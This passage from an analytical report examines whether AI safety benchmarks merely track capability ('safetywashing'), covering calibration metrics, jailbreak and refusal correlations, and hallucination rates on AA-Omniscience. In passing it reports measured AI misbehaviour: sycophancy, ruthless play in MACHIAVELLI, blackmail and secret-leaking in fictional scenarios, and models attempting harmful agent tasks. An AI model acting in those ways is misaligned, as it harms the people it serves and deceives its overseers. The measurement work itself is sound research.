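| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Researchers often use TruthfulQA to study truthfulness and deception, but it correlates more strongly with the capability score than MATH does (61.5%), even though MATH is one of the twelve tests that make up the score. A higher TruthfulQA result may well reflect a more capable model rather than a more honest one.

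The GPQA result is less damaging than it looks. GPQA is a set of very hard questions intended for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors. Smarter models answer more of the questions, but an oversight experiment would measure something else, such as whether a non-expert can reach the right answer with help from a model that may be misleading them. Ren and colleagues reply that current oversight evaluations don't isolate a safety property, but the 77.7% doesn't establish this by itself.

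A negative correlation means that more capable models do worse on the safety benchmark. WMDP's correlation had to be negative because its safety score is just accuracy reversed. The sycophancy result is more worrying, since nothing in the scoring forces more capable models to flatter people more.

Tests of false statements gave mixed results. When chat models answered the TruthfulQA questions in a sentence or two, the correlation between truthfulness and capability fell from 81.2% to 32.8%. A model can be truthful on this measure by saying "I have no comment", and requiring answers to be informative as well raised the correlation to 72.9%. For HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise hallucinated text, the correlation with capability ranged from 18.4% on question answering to 89.2% on dialogue. Ren and colleagues conclude that hallucination tests are generally prone to safetywashing,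 which seems too strong because several of their own correlations for chat models are under 40%.

### Calibration

For calibration the team changed the procedure. They correlated each model's calibration with its accuracy on the same set of questions, and left the general capability score out. They subtracted each error from 1 first, so a positive correlation means that more accurate models are better calibrated. These are the figures for chat models:

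| Questions | Brier score | RMS calibration error | RMS error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 95.5% | 20.1% | −8.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 99.2% | 47.9% | −7.0% |
| MedQA | 83.4% | 38.6% | 31.0% |

On MMLU, the Brier score correlates almost perfectly with accuracy because it partly measures accuracy, while RMS calibration error is nearly independent of it. Image classifiers showed the same pattern, with correlations of 98.5% for the Brier score and 15.2% for RMS calibration error. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models. RMS calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which is consistent with other researchers' finding that post-training damages calibration.

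They say the results don't change much with the dataset or temperature scaling. That's fair for the Brier score, but RMS error on PIQA is above their 40% threshold, and temperature scaling moves the MMLU figure from slightly positive to slightly negative.

The switch from the capability score to accuracy matters too. Three rankings of the same models constrain one another, so if we know two of the correlations we can work out limits on the third:

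$$r_{xy}\,r_{yz} \;\pm\; \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}.$$

Among chat models, MMLU accuracy had an 83.2% correlation with the general capability score, and RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation with MMLU accuracy. Given these two figures, the correlation between RMS calibration error and general capability could lie anywhere from about −38% to 71%. It's probably nearer the middle, around 17%, but the published figures don't rule out a strong link. The same calculation for the Brier score gives a range of 63% to 96%, so the finding that it correlates strongly with general capability still holds.

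### Conclusions and recommendations

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including older robustness tests and those for alignment with human preferences, scalable oversight and truthfulness. Benchmarks for bias, jailbreak resistance and calibration had low correlations. Ren and colleagues also argue that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks will correlate with capability, and they call alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from broad risks down to research problems, counterproductive as a guide to research. Their data support the first claim much better than the second, because showing that some popular benchmarks measure capability doesn't show that alignment theory leads researchers to the wrong problems.

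The paper recommends that people who build a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and try to keep that correlation low. It also recommends that developers not claim improved safety without differential progress, and that they recheck old benchmarks as training methods change. In one example from the paper, Google DeepMind reported results on one part of a bias test called BBQ as safety results. That part had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, and the test's creators had included it only as a comparison for the part that measures bias.

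The study tested some of its own team's benchmarks, and not all of them did well. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, co-authored ETHICS, which the study places among the tests most open to safetywashing. He also co-authored two that came out well, WMDP and HarmBench, the source of the jailbreak tests.

### How far to trust the correlations

Twenty-six models is a small sample. The approximate 95% confidence interval around the 20.1% correlation for RMS calibration error on MMLU runs from about −20% to 55%, and the interval around TruthfulQA's 81.2% runs from 62% to 91%. We can be confident that these two differ, but not about which side of the 40% line a middling benchmark falls on. CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, had a correlation of 28.5% among chat models and −31.6% among base models, and sampling noise could account for a good part of the difference.

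Even those intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the models are independent of each other. Eight of the 26 chat models belong to one series, Qwen-1.5, and share much of their training. The sample also leaves out the leading commercial models of the time, which were hard to test because the calculations need probabilities that their developers don't fully release. When the team added GPT-4o to a reduced version of the capability score, it scored clearly higher than every other model, with 100% on one of the common-sense tests and above 94% on two others. Those tests are too easy to rank the models that came after GPT-4o, so anyone repeating the study today would need harder ones.

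Rank correlation also ignores how much a score changes. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures how ruthlessly a model plays, barely changed from one model to the next, yet their correlation with capability was −49.9%, which looks like a clear decline in safety as capability rises. Ren and colleagues notice this and also report slopes for some benchmarks.

A bigger problem is that developers can't use a correlation across models to predict what will happen when they change one model. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, but a team could tune a model to stop repeating popular myths and raise its score without making it more capable. Post-training can also change the correlation. When testers made harmful requests without a jailbreak, the correlation between refusing and capability was −65.5% among base models and −18.2% among chat models. The correlation therefore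 partly reflects how developers trained the models in the sample.

The team partly accepts this point. They say the Brier score may isolate calibration well enough when researchers compare methods on one fixed model, but they don't trust researchers to stick to that restriction. Earlier work on corrupted images had metrics that controlled for general ability, and later papers drifted away from them. The team therefore prefers metrics with the control built in.

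A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero and pass their test. Safety benchmarks can have many other flaws. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had defined in advance. It also found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which treat a rude remark and a dangerous instruction as equal failures.

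The study also left out some areas, including anomaly detection (noticing when an input or a model's behaviour is out of the ordinary), because they lacked well-established benchmarks. This leaves a gap for hallucination detection, which is a similar task. The calibration results don't fill that gap, since RMS calibration error doesn't measure discrimination and all three question sets were multiple choice.

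### Later models

The general factor also appears in newer data. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 capability benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis and again found one large component, plus a much smaller second one that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component seemed good at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, and weak at vision and perhaps maths.

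Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that including models released years apart pushes correlations up, because such models differ on almost any task. The 2024 study by Ren and colleagues had a similar spread, with models from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, so its high correlations may overstate how closely the same benchmarks would track capability among a handful of leading models.

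The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?*, in which independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They used a simpler capability score, the average of normalised results on MMLU and GPQA. In one of the safety benchmarks, R-Judge, the model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe.

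Whether R-Judge looked like a capability test depended on the scoring metric. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly calls safe, correlated at only 0.16. Specificity is the better safety metric by the 40% rule, but it is useless on its own because a model that calls every record safe gets a perfect score.

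Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 across their first nine models but 0.16 across twenty. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with eighteen. Wang and colleagues estimate that a sample of eighteen can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, well above Ren and colleagues' threshold of 0.40.

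Another weakness of AgentHarm for this purpose is that it counts an agent as safe if it tries to do harm and fails. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on it but the second-lowest GPQA score in the comparison. It may be safe mainly because it isn't very good at long tasks.

Capability was less closely related to two other safety measures, how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios and how well it resisted jailbreaks. When the researchers widened the original panel to 40 models, the correlation between capability and the blackmail scenario results went from −0.44 to −0.16. For jailbreaks, it went from 0.08 to 0.34 with 41 models. The 2024 study found negative correlations on its jailbreak tests, so the relationship may have weakened or reversed as developers put more work into refusals. However, the two studies used different prompts and models, and both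 changes within the newer study could be due to chance.

Among models from the same developer, the correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others, averaging −0.14 for the blackmail scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Similarly capable models from different developers could score very differently. Among the more capable models, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. This suggests that a developer's choices matter more than capability on these measures, though Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They also planned each stage of the study after seeing earlier results and treat all their analysis as exploratory.

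Some safety properties of agents may get worse as models become more capable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a survey by Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

Wang and colleagues didn't test calibration. The closest later check is by Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that calibration error didn't track accuracy in base models that answered directly. When models were overconfident, the two had little correlation beyond the limit that accuracy itself sets. When models were underconfident, the error shrank only as accuracy approached 100%. This agrees with the low figure for RMS calibration error on MMLU, and it comes from written answers instead of multiple choice. But both teams compared calibration error with accuracy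 on the same questions, not with a general capability score.

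## Why does the answer change with the metric?

Whether calibration looks separate from capability depends on the metric. On the same MMLU questions, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 20.1% for RMS calibration error and 95.5% for the Brier score. Most of that gap comes from how the Brier score is calculated.

### Splitting the Brier score

Take all the answers to which a model gives confidence $c$, and let $q$ be the share of them that are right. Each right answer adds $(1-c)^2$ to the Brier score and each wrong one adds $c^2$, so the average for the group is

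$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 \;=\; c^2 - 2cq + q.$$

Adding and subtracting $q^2$ turns this into

$$(c-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

A real model gives many levels of confidence. If a share $w_k$ of its answers have confidence $c_k$, and a share $q_k$ of those are right, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,(c_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,q_k(1-q_k)}_{\text{refinement term}}.$$

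The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term uses the confidence scores only to group the answers. It is highest, at 0.25, for a group in which half the answers are right, and falls to 0.16 when 80% are right, 0.09 when 90% are right and about 0.01 when 99% are right. So a model that learns more facts will usually get a smaller refinement term and a better Brier score, even if it is no better at judging its own answers.

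The refinement term also splits in two. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, includes the derivation. With $a$ for the model's overall accuracy,

$$\sum_k w_k\,q_k(1-q_k) \;=\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,(q_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. Resolution is large when the model's accuracy varies widely across confidence levels, so it is closely related to discrimination.

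When accuracy is above 50%, uncertainty falls as accuracy rises. Below 50%, uncertainty rises with accuracy, from 0.09 at 10% accuracy to 0.21 at 30%. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore triple its accuracy on a very hard test and get a worse Brier score. That is roughly what happened with the Python programs in the 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues.

The split doesn't exactly reproduce Ren and colleagues' scores, because their Brier formula averages the squared error over all the options in a multiple-choice question, while the split applies to the confidence in the chosen answer. The two are identical only when there are two options. The split still explains why their Brier scores followed accuracy so closely.

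### Three invented models

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. Model B is right 90% of the time and always gives 90%. Model C is also right 90% of the time but always gives 100%.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
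| C | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A is perfectly calibrated and C is overconfident, but C's Brier score is less than half of A's. A company that replaced A with C and used the Brier score to measure calibration would report an improvement when calibration had got worse.

C's overconfidence barely affects its Brier score because the calibration term squares the error, so an error of 10 points adds only 0.01. A model that is right 90% of the time could give every answer 52% confidence, an error of 38 points, and still have a Brier score of about 0.23, slightly better than A's.

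That doesn't make the refinement term pure capability. Suppose a fourth model, D, is right 60% of the time like A, but gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 30% to the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half. D is as accurate and as well calibrated as A, but its Brier score is 0.15 instead of 0.24, and its AUROC is about 0.81 instead of 0.5. D is more useful because its user knows which answers to check. RMS calibration error, which Ren and colleagues recommend for comparing models, gives A and D the same perfect score because it leaves out discrimination as well as the effect of accuracy on the Brier score.

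### Reading a current benchmark

Researchers still use the Brier score to compare models' calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence score with each answer. The questions included spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

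The paper concludes that accuracy and calibration don't always go together, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (82.7% right), isn't the best calibrated. But the model it names as best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, has the same reported Brier score, 0.103. The benchmark has better evidence for this conclusion in the results of a human volunteer, who got only 70.5% of the questions right and still had a Brier score of 0.105.

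From those figures, the uncertainty term is 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. Each would get that Brier score by giving every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy. The volunteer's actual confidence scores lowered it by 0.103, and Gemini's by only 0.040. So the volunteer probably had a much better sense of which answers were right, even though the two Brier scores are almost the same. This is one person, who had a minute per question and access to the internet, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

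The benchmark's baseline has a similar problem. Someone who guesses at random among four options with 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Model A would also do worse, at 0.24, despite perfect calibration. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show poor calibration. The refinement term can't exceed 0.25, so the calibration term must be at least 0.117, which means an RMS calibration error of at least 34 points. ffrench-Constant and colleagues are right to call the model severely miscalibrated.

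They also report that the larger model in each generation had the lower Brier score, and they credit scale with better calibration. The Brier scores can't establish this because larger models usually know more, which also lowers the score. ECE and the Brier score can even move in opposite directions within a family of models. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) reports that on one language task, judging how the meanings of two sentences relate, ECE fell as the models got smaller while the Brier score rose. A developer could cite ECE to claim that the small models were better calibrated, or the Brier score to claim that the large ones were.

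### Calibration error can follow accuracy too

Switching to calibration error doesn't always remove the effect of accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out what happens when a model gives the same confidence $c$ to every answer:

$$\text{ECE} = \lvert a - c\rvert \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = c^2 + a(1-2c).$$

Any fixed confidence above the model's accuracy therefore behaves like constant certainty, with an ECE that falls as the model learns more.

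Real models can come close to this. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. One of the two tests was ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Shen used 200 of these questions to fit corrections and 1,271 for testing.

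The table gives the ARC-Challenge results in order of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE as stated | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.538 |
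| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.544 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.091 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.531 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |

The error on the stated confidence falls from 0.687 to 0.023 as accuracy rises. Shen points out that this happens because accuracy climbs towards a confidence level that hardly changes. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00. The drop in error therefore doesn't show that the larger models are far better at judging themselves.

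Average stated confidence differed little between the two Gemma models at either end. If each was overconfident throughout, it was about 94% for the smallest and 96% for the 12-billion-parameter version, while accuracy rose by 64 points.

### What Platt scaling does

The last two ECE columns show what happens after a correction to the stated confidence. Temperature scaling converts each confidence to log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, divides by a constant and converts back. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, also adds a constant:

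$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(s\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The evaluator picks the slope $s$ and the shift $b$ that best fit a set of questions with known answers. Setting $b$ to zero gives temperature scaling again.

The shift matters a lot for weak, overconfident models. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence and is right 40% of the time. The log-odds of 90% are about 2.2. Temperature scaling divides this by a positive number, so the result stays above zero and the corrected confidence stays above 50%. With $s=1$ and a shift of −2.6, Platt scaling brings the log-odds to about −0.4, or 40% confidence.

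Shen proves that if all of a model's confidence scores are above 50% and its accuracy is below 50%, its ECE after temperature scaling is still greater than 0.5 minus its accuracy. For the smallest Qwen model, this lower limit is 0.163. Temperature scaling reduced the model's ECE to 0.168, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.022.

Neither correction helps a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The same Platt correction that lowers a stated confidence of 90% to 40% lowers 95% to about 58%, so the more confident answer still ranks higher. A strictly increasing correction keeps answers in the same order and creates no ties, so AUROC stays the same.

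The same is true of cutoffs. A cutoff of 50% on corrected confidence keeps the same answers as a cutoff of about 93% on stated confidence. Shen's Proposition 2 states that a strictly increasing correction does not change the available combinations of how many answers are kept and how many of those are wrong. Platt scaling is strictly increasing when its slope is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and test.

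"Strictly" matters because isotonic regression, another common correction, fits a step function that never decreases but can stay flat. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from about 20 to about five, so many answers with different confidence scores became tied.

### Correlations in Shen's table

The table also allows a small version of the test from the safetywashing study. Shen doesn't report the correlations below, which were calculated for this report from Shen's published figures.

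With the lowest ECE or the highest AUROC ranked first, Spearman's formula for eleven models becomes $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2/1320$.

| Measure compared with accuracy | Sum of squared rank differences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ECE as stated | 10 | 0.95 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 46.5 | 0.79 |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 202 | 0.08 |
| AUROC | 108 | 0.51 |

The same answers from the same models give a correlation with capability anywhere between 0.08 and 0.95, depending on the metric. Stated confidence appears almost perfectly correlated with capability. Platt scaling nearly removes that correlation, but temperature scaling leaves most of it because it can't fix the weakest models.

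Eleven small models and one test are weak evidence. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are −0.55 to 0.65 for the 0.08 correlation and −0.13 to 0.85 for the 0.51 correlation. Dropping one model, Gemma 3 12B, raises the AUROC correlation from 0.51 to 0.83. The models also come from only three families, so they aren't independent.

On TruthfulQA, the other test Shen used, the correlations are 0.98 for ECE as stated, 0.27 for ECE after Platt scaling and 0.81 for AUROC. Shen had to shuffle the answer options first, because that version always listed the correct one first and a model that always chose the first option would have scored perfectly. The contrast between stated and Platt-scaled ECE holds on both tests. The relationship between AUROC and accuracy is much less clear.

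The 0.08 is also less impressive than it looks. Shen fitted each correction on 200 questions, and accuracy measured on 200 questions can easily be off by two or three points by chance. Most of the corrected errors are between 0.015 and 0.05, so much of their order may be noise.

A low corrected error doesn't make a model useful either. The smallest Qwen model has the second-lowest error after Platt scaling, but its AUROC is 0.522 and it gets two thirds of the questions wrong.

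Shen also looked for a confidence cutoff above which the error rate would be below 20%, with a statistical guarantee at the 95% level. The procedure found one for only three of the 22 combinations, and for none when the limit was 10%. For one of the three, Qwen2.5 14B on ARC-Challenge, the cutoff kept 99.8% of the answers and lowered the error rate only from 8.2% to 8.1%, so the model passed because it already answered most of the questions correctly.

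### Checking where a gain came from

The cleanest check is to compare a model's Brier scores before and after changing its confidence but not its answers. The uncertainty term then stays fixed, so any fall in the score must come from better calibration or resolution. If a developer got model C to give 90% confidence instead of 100%, its Brier score would fall from 0.10 to 0.09, entirely because of better calibration.

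*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares reasoning models' stated confidence with the confidence a probe reads from their internal state. It warns that the uncertainty term is comparable only within one model and one dataset. The probe did better on both calibration, with a term near zero, and resolution. Grouping confidence scores into ten bins made the split inexact, by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence. That is a large part of the 0.01 that separates B from C, so small gains in the calibration term should be interpreted with care.

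Training often changes a model's answers along with its confidence, and different models give different answers. One way to separate calibration from accuracy is to compare models that happen to be equally accurate. In Shen's table, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B both get about 75% right, but Llama's ECE is 0.164 and Qwen's is 0.229, a difference that accuracy can't explain.

Yang and colleagues artificially match the accuracy of small and large versions of three families of open models, and of models with and without extended reasoning. They keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, as Hager and colleagues did with three models. They also reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's, and have both models score the same pool of answers.

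Before matching, larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in expected calibration error (ECE). The correlation across 40 comparisons was −0.67, which is negative because higher accuracy goes with lower ECE. After matching, the ranking of small and large models reversed in 0% to 53% of cases, depending on the setup. Across 120 comparisons of both kinds, at least one of the three methods reversed the original ECE ranking about 72% of the time.

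These reversals are good evidence that raw scores mislead, but reweighting can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. In the invented example, lowering C's accuracy to A's 60% means giving each right answer a weight of 2/3 and each wrong answer a weight of 4. C's ECE becomes 0.40, and A now correctly scores better. But the same weights give B an ECE of 0.30, even though B is perfectly calibrated, because they lower its accuracy from 90% to 60% while its confidence stays at 90%. So some of the models that lost their advantage after reweighting may have been well calibrated all along. Comparing models that are equally accurate without reweighting avoids this problem, but it depends on finding such models.

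Another useful check is to recalibrate every model in the same way before comparing them. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that a correction applied after training can reduce only the calibration term of the Brier score, so any remaining differences in the score come from accuracy and discrimination. If two models have very different errors before Platt scaling but similar errors after it, as most of Shen's models do, the original gap was mainly an offset that a few hundred labelled questions could remove.

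However, recalibration can't show where the offset came from, because it removes a gain from a developer's work on overconfidence just as thoroughly as a gain from higher accuracy. Reporting the average stated confidence alongside the accuracy shows which of the two changed.

The corrections also have to be fitted again for each model and task, so a low error after recalibration applies only to the kind of question used for fitting. For the 14 model-task combinations where temperature scaling was feasible, Shen found an average ECE of 0.157 with a single temperature, 0.155 with one per task and 0.072 with one per combination. When Shen applied cutoffs chosen on ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points.

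The last check, recommended by Ren and colleagues, is to report the measure's correlation with capability across many models. The figure needs to come with the method used to get the confidence. Their 20.1% differs sharply from the 0.95 in Shen's table, probably in large part because Ren and colleagues used the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options, while Shen used numbers that the models stated and that hardly varied. The models, questions and error measure also differ.

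Pooling several methods can hide the link with accuracy. When Xia and colleagues combined results from all their models and methods, they found only weak correlations with accuracy, including −0.17 for the Brier score. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that tends to give smaller values than Spearman's. Methods differed as much on the Brier score as on calibration error, and these differences can easily hide the effect of accuracy.

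A correlation from a handful of models can also depend on how the evaluator marks the answers. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four models on how efficiently their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and originally found a perfect negative correlation (−1.00) between this measure and accuracy. But the length of the answers had biased the automatic marking. After Cacioli corrected it, the correlation was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on another.

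## Do models hallucinate less as they become more capable?

Newer models usually give fewer false answers, but that doesn't show they are better at recognising what they don't know. A model that learns every country's capital stops inventing capitals, even if it still guesses whenever it doesn't know something else. A model that hasn't learned the capitals could also stop inventing them by saying "I don't know" more often.

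A little algebra separates the two. Let $a$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly. Let $h$ be its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, the share of the other questions that it answers wrongly. Then

$$\text{false answers as a share of all questions} = h\,(1-a).$$

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly ($a$) and gives false answers to 50% of the rest ($h$) gives false answers to 20% of all questions. It can halve that rate by learning enough to raise $a$ to 80%, or by declining more questions, which lowers $h$ to 25%.

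OpenAI's PersonQA results show how different the two can be. On the natural reading of the figures, GPT-4.5 would have given false answers to 16% of the questions rather than 19% if $h$ had stayed at GPT-4o's 72% instead of rising to 86%. The improvement therefore came entirely from greater knowledge, and a greater tendency to guess offset a small part of it.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer, such as a name, date or number (Jackson, Keating et al., *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One answer, for example, is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

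The models can't search the web. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $n$ are the numbers of responses in those four groups, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+n} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+n}.$$

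Artificial Analysis originally called the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many answers wrong as right scores zero.

Jackson and colleagues report accuracy and hallucination rates for several leading models of the time. The shares of wrong answers below, and all the net scores except Claude 4.1 Opus's, are calculated from those rates using the formulas.

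| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku got fewer than half as many questions right as GPT-5 but had a better net score, because it mostly declined questions it couldn't answer. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of all 36 models, and only two others scored above zero.

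A program that printed "I don't know" 6,000 times would therefore have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but note that no real model came close to declining every question; the most cautious declined 58%. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. The fourth-place result is a fair criticism of the net score as a ranking of useful models, but it also shows that most of the late-2025 models would have scored better by declining every question.

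The paper also compares these results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests of general capability, and concludes that overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict low hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, a much older model, did well on AA-Omniscience. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the model's hallucination rate as 51%, one of the lowest. Among models with published sizes, bigger ones were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

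The evidence for this conclusion is a set of scatter plots and some well-chosen examples, with no correlation coefficient, so it doesn't rule out a modest link. Repeating the comparison with version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index wouldn't settle the matter, because that version included AA-Omniscience as one of its ten tests, so the index score partly reflects the AA-Omniscience score.

### A year of results

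Artificial Analysis reports that the best net score on the original questions rose from 4.8 to 33, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By September 2026, the best score was 44, achieved by GPT-6 Astra, according to the *AA-Omniscience* results page. The most accurate model on that page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43.

Those two figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 24% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 31% wrong, with a rate of 48%. Anthropic's newer model gave fewer false answers because it knew far more, but when it didn't know, it was considerably more likely than the older one to answer anyway. A similar calculation gives only an upper limit for GPT-6 Astra. It wasn't among the three most accurate entries, so it got at most 65% right, and with a net score of 44 its hallucination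 rate was at most about 60%.

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in September, 1%, but it was not the most capable or most useful model on the list. It has only about a billion parameters, which leaves very little room to store obscure facts about tax law and coal coke, so the most likely explanation for its low rate is that it declined to answer nearly every question.

Artificial Analysis then replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The figures from the two versions aren't comparable, and the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page warns that most models score lower on the new one simply because those questions are gone. In its November 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

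The formulas allow a closer look at these models too. With net score and hallucination rate written as fractions, accuracy is

$$a = \frac{\text{net score} + h}{1+h}.$$

Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, so it got about 59% of the questions right and under 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 was again the most accurate model, with 68% right, but its net score was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Carbon therefore gave less than a quarter as many false answers as Fable 5.1. Argon was even more cautious than Carbon. Its net score wasn't in the top three, so it got at most about 48% right.

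A year earlier, Google's models had been among the most likely to guess. In November 2025, the hallucination rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. The change of version probably affects this comparison only slightly, since removing questions that a model had answered correctly doesn't change its hallucination rate. Over the same year, Anthropic's most accurate models became more likely to guess. Both companies' models became more capable, but their hallucination rates moved in opposite directions.

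### Why base models make things up

In an OpenAI paper, Adam Kalai and three colleagues explain hallucination in two parts, one for each stage of training. They first ask why a base model would produce falsehoods even if all its training text were true.

Their argument turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods chosen at random, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting, by calling a statement valid if it gives the statement a high enough probability. The paper proves that a model which sorts badly must also write falsehoods. If $\mathcal V$ is the set of valid statements and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible errors, then

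$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2\cdot(\text{error rate when sorting}) \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

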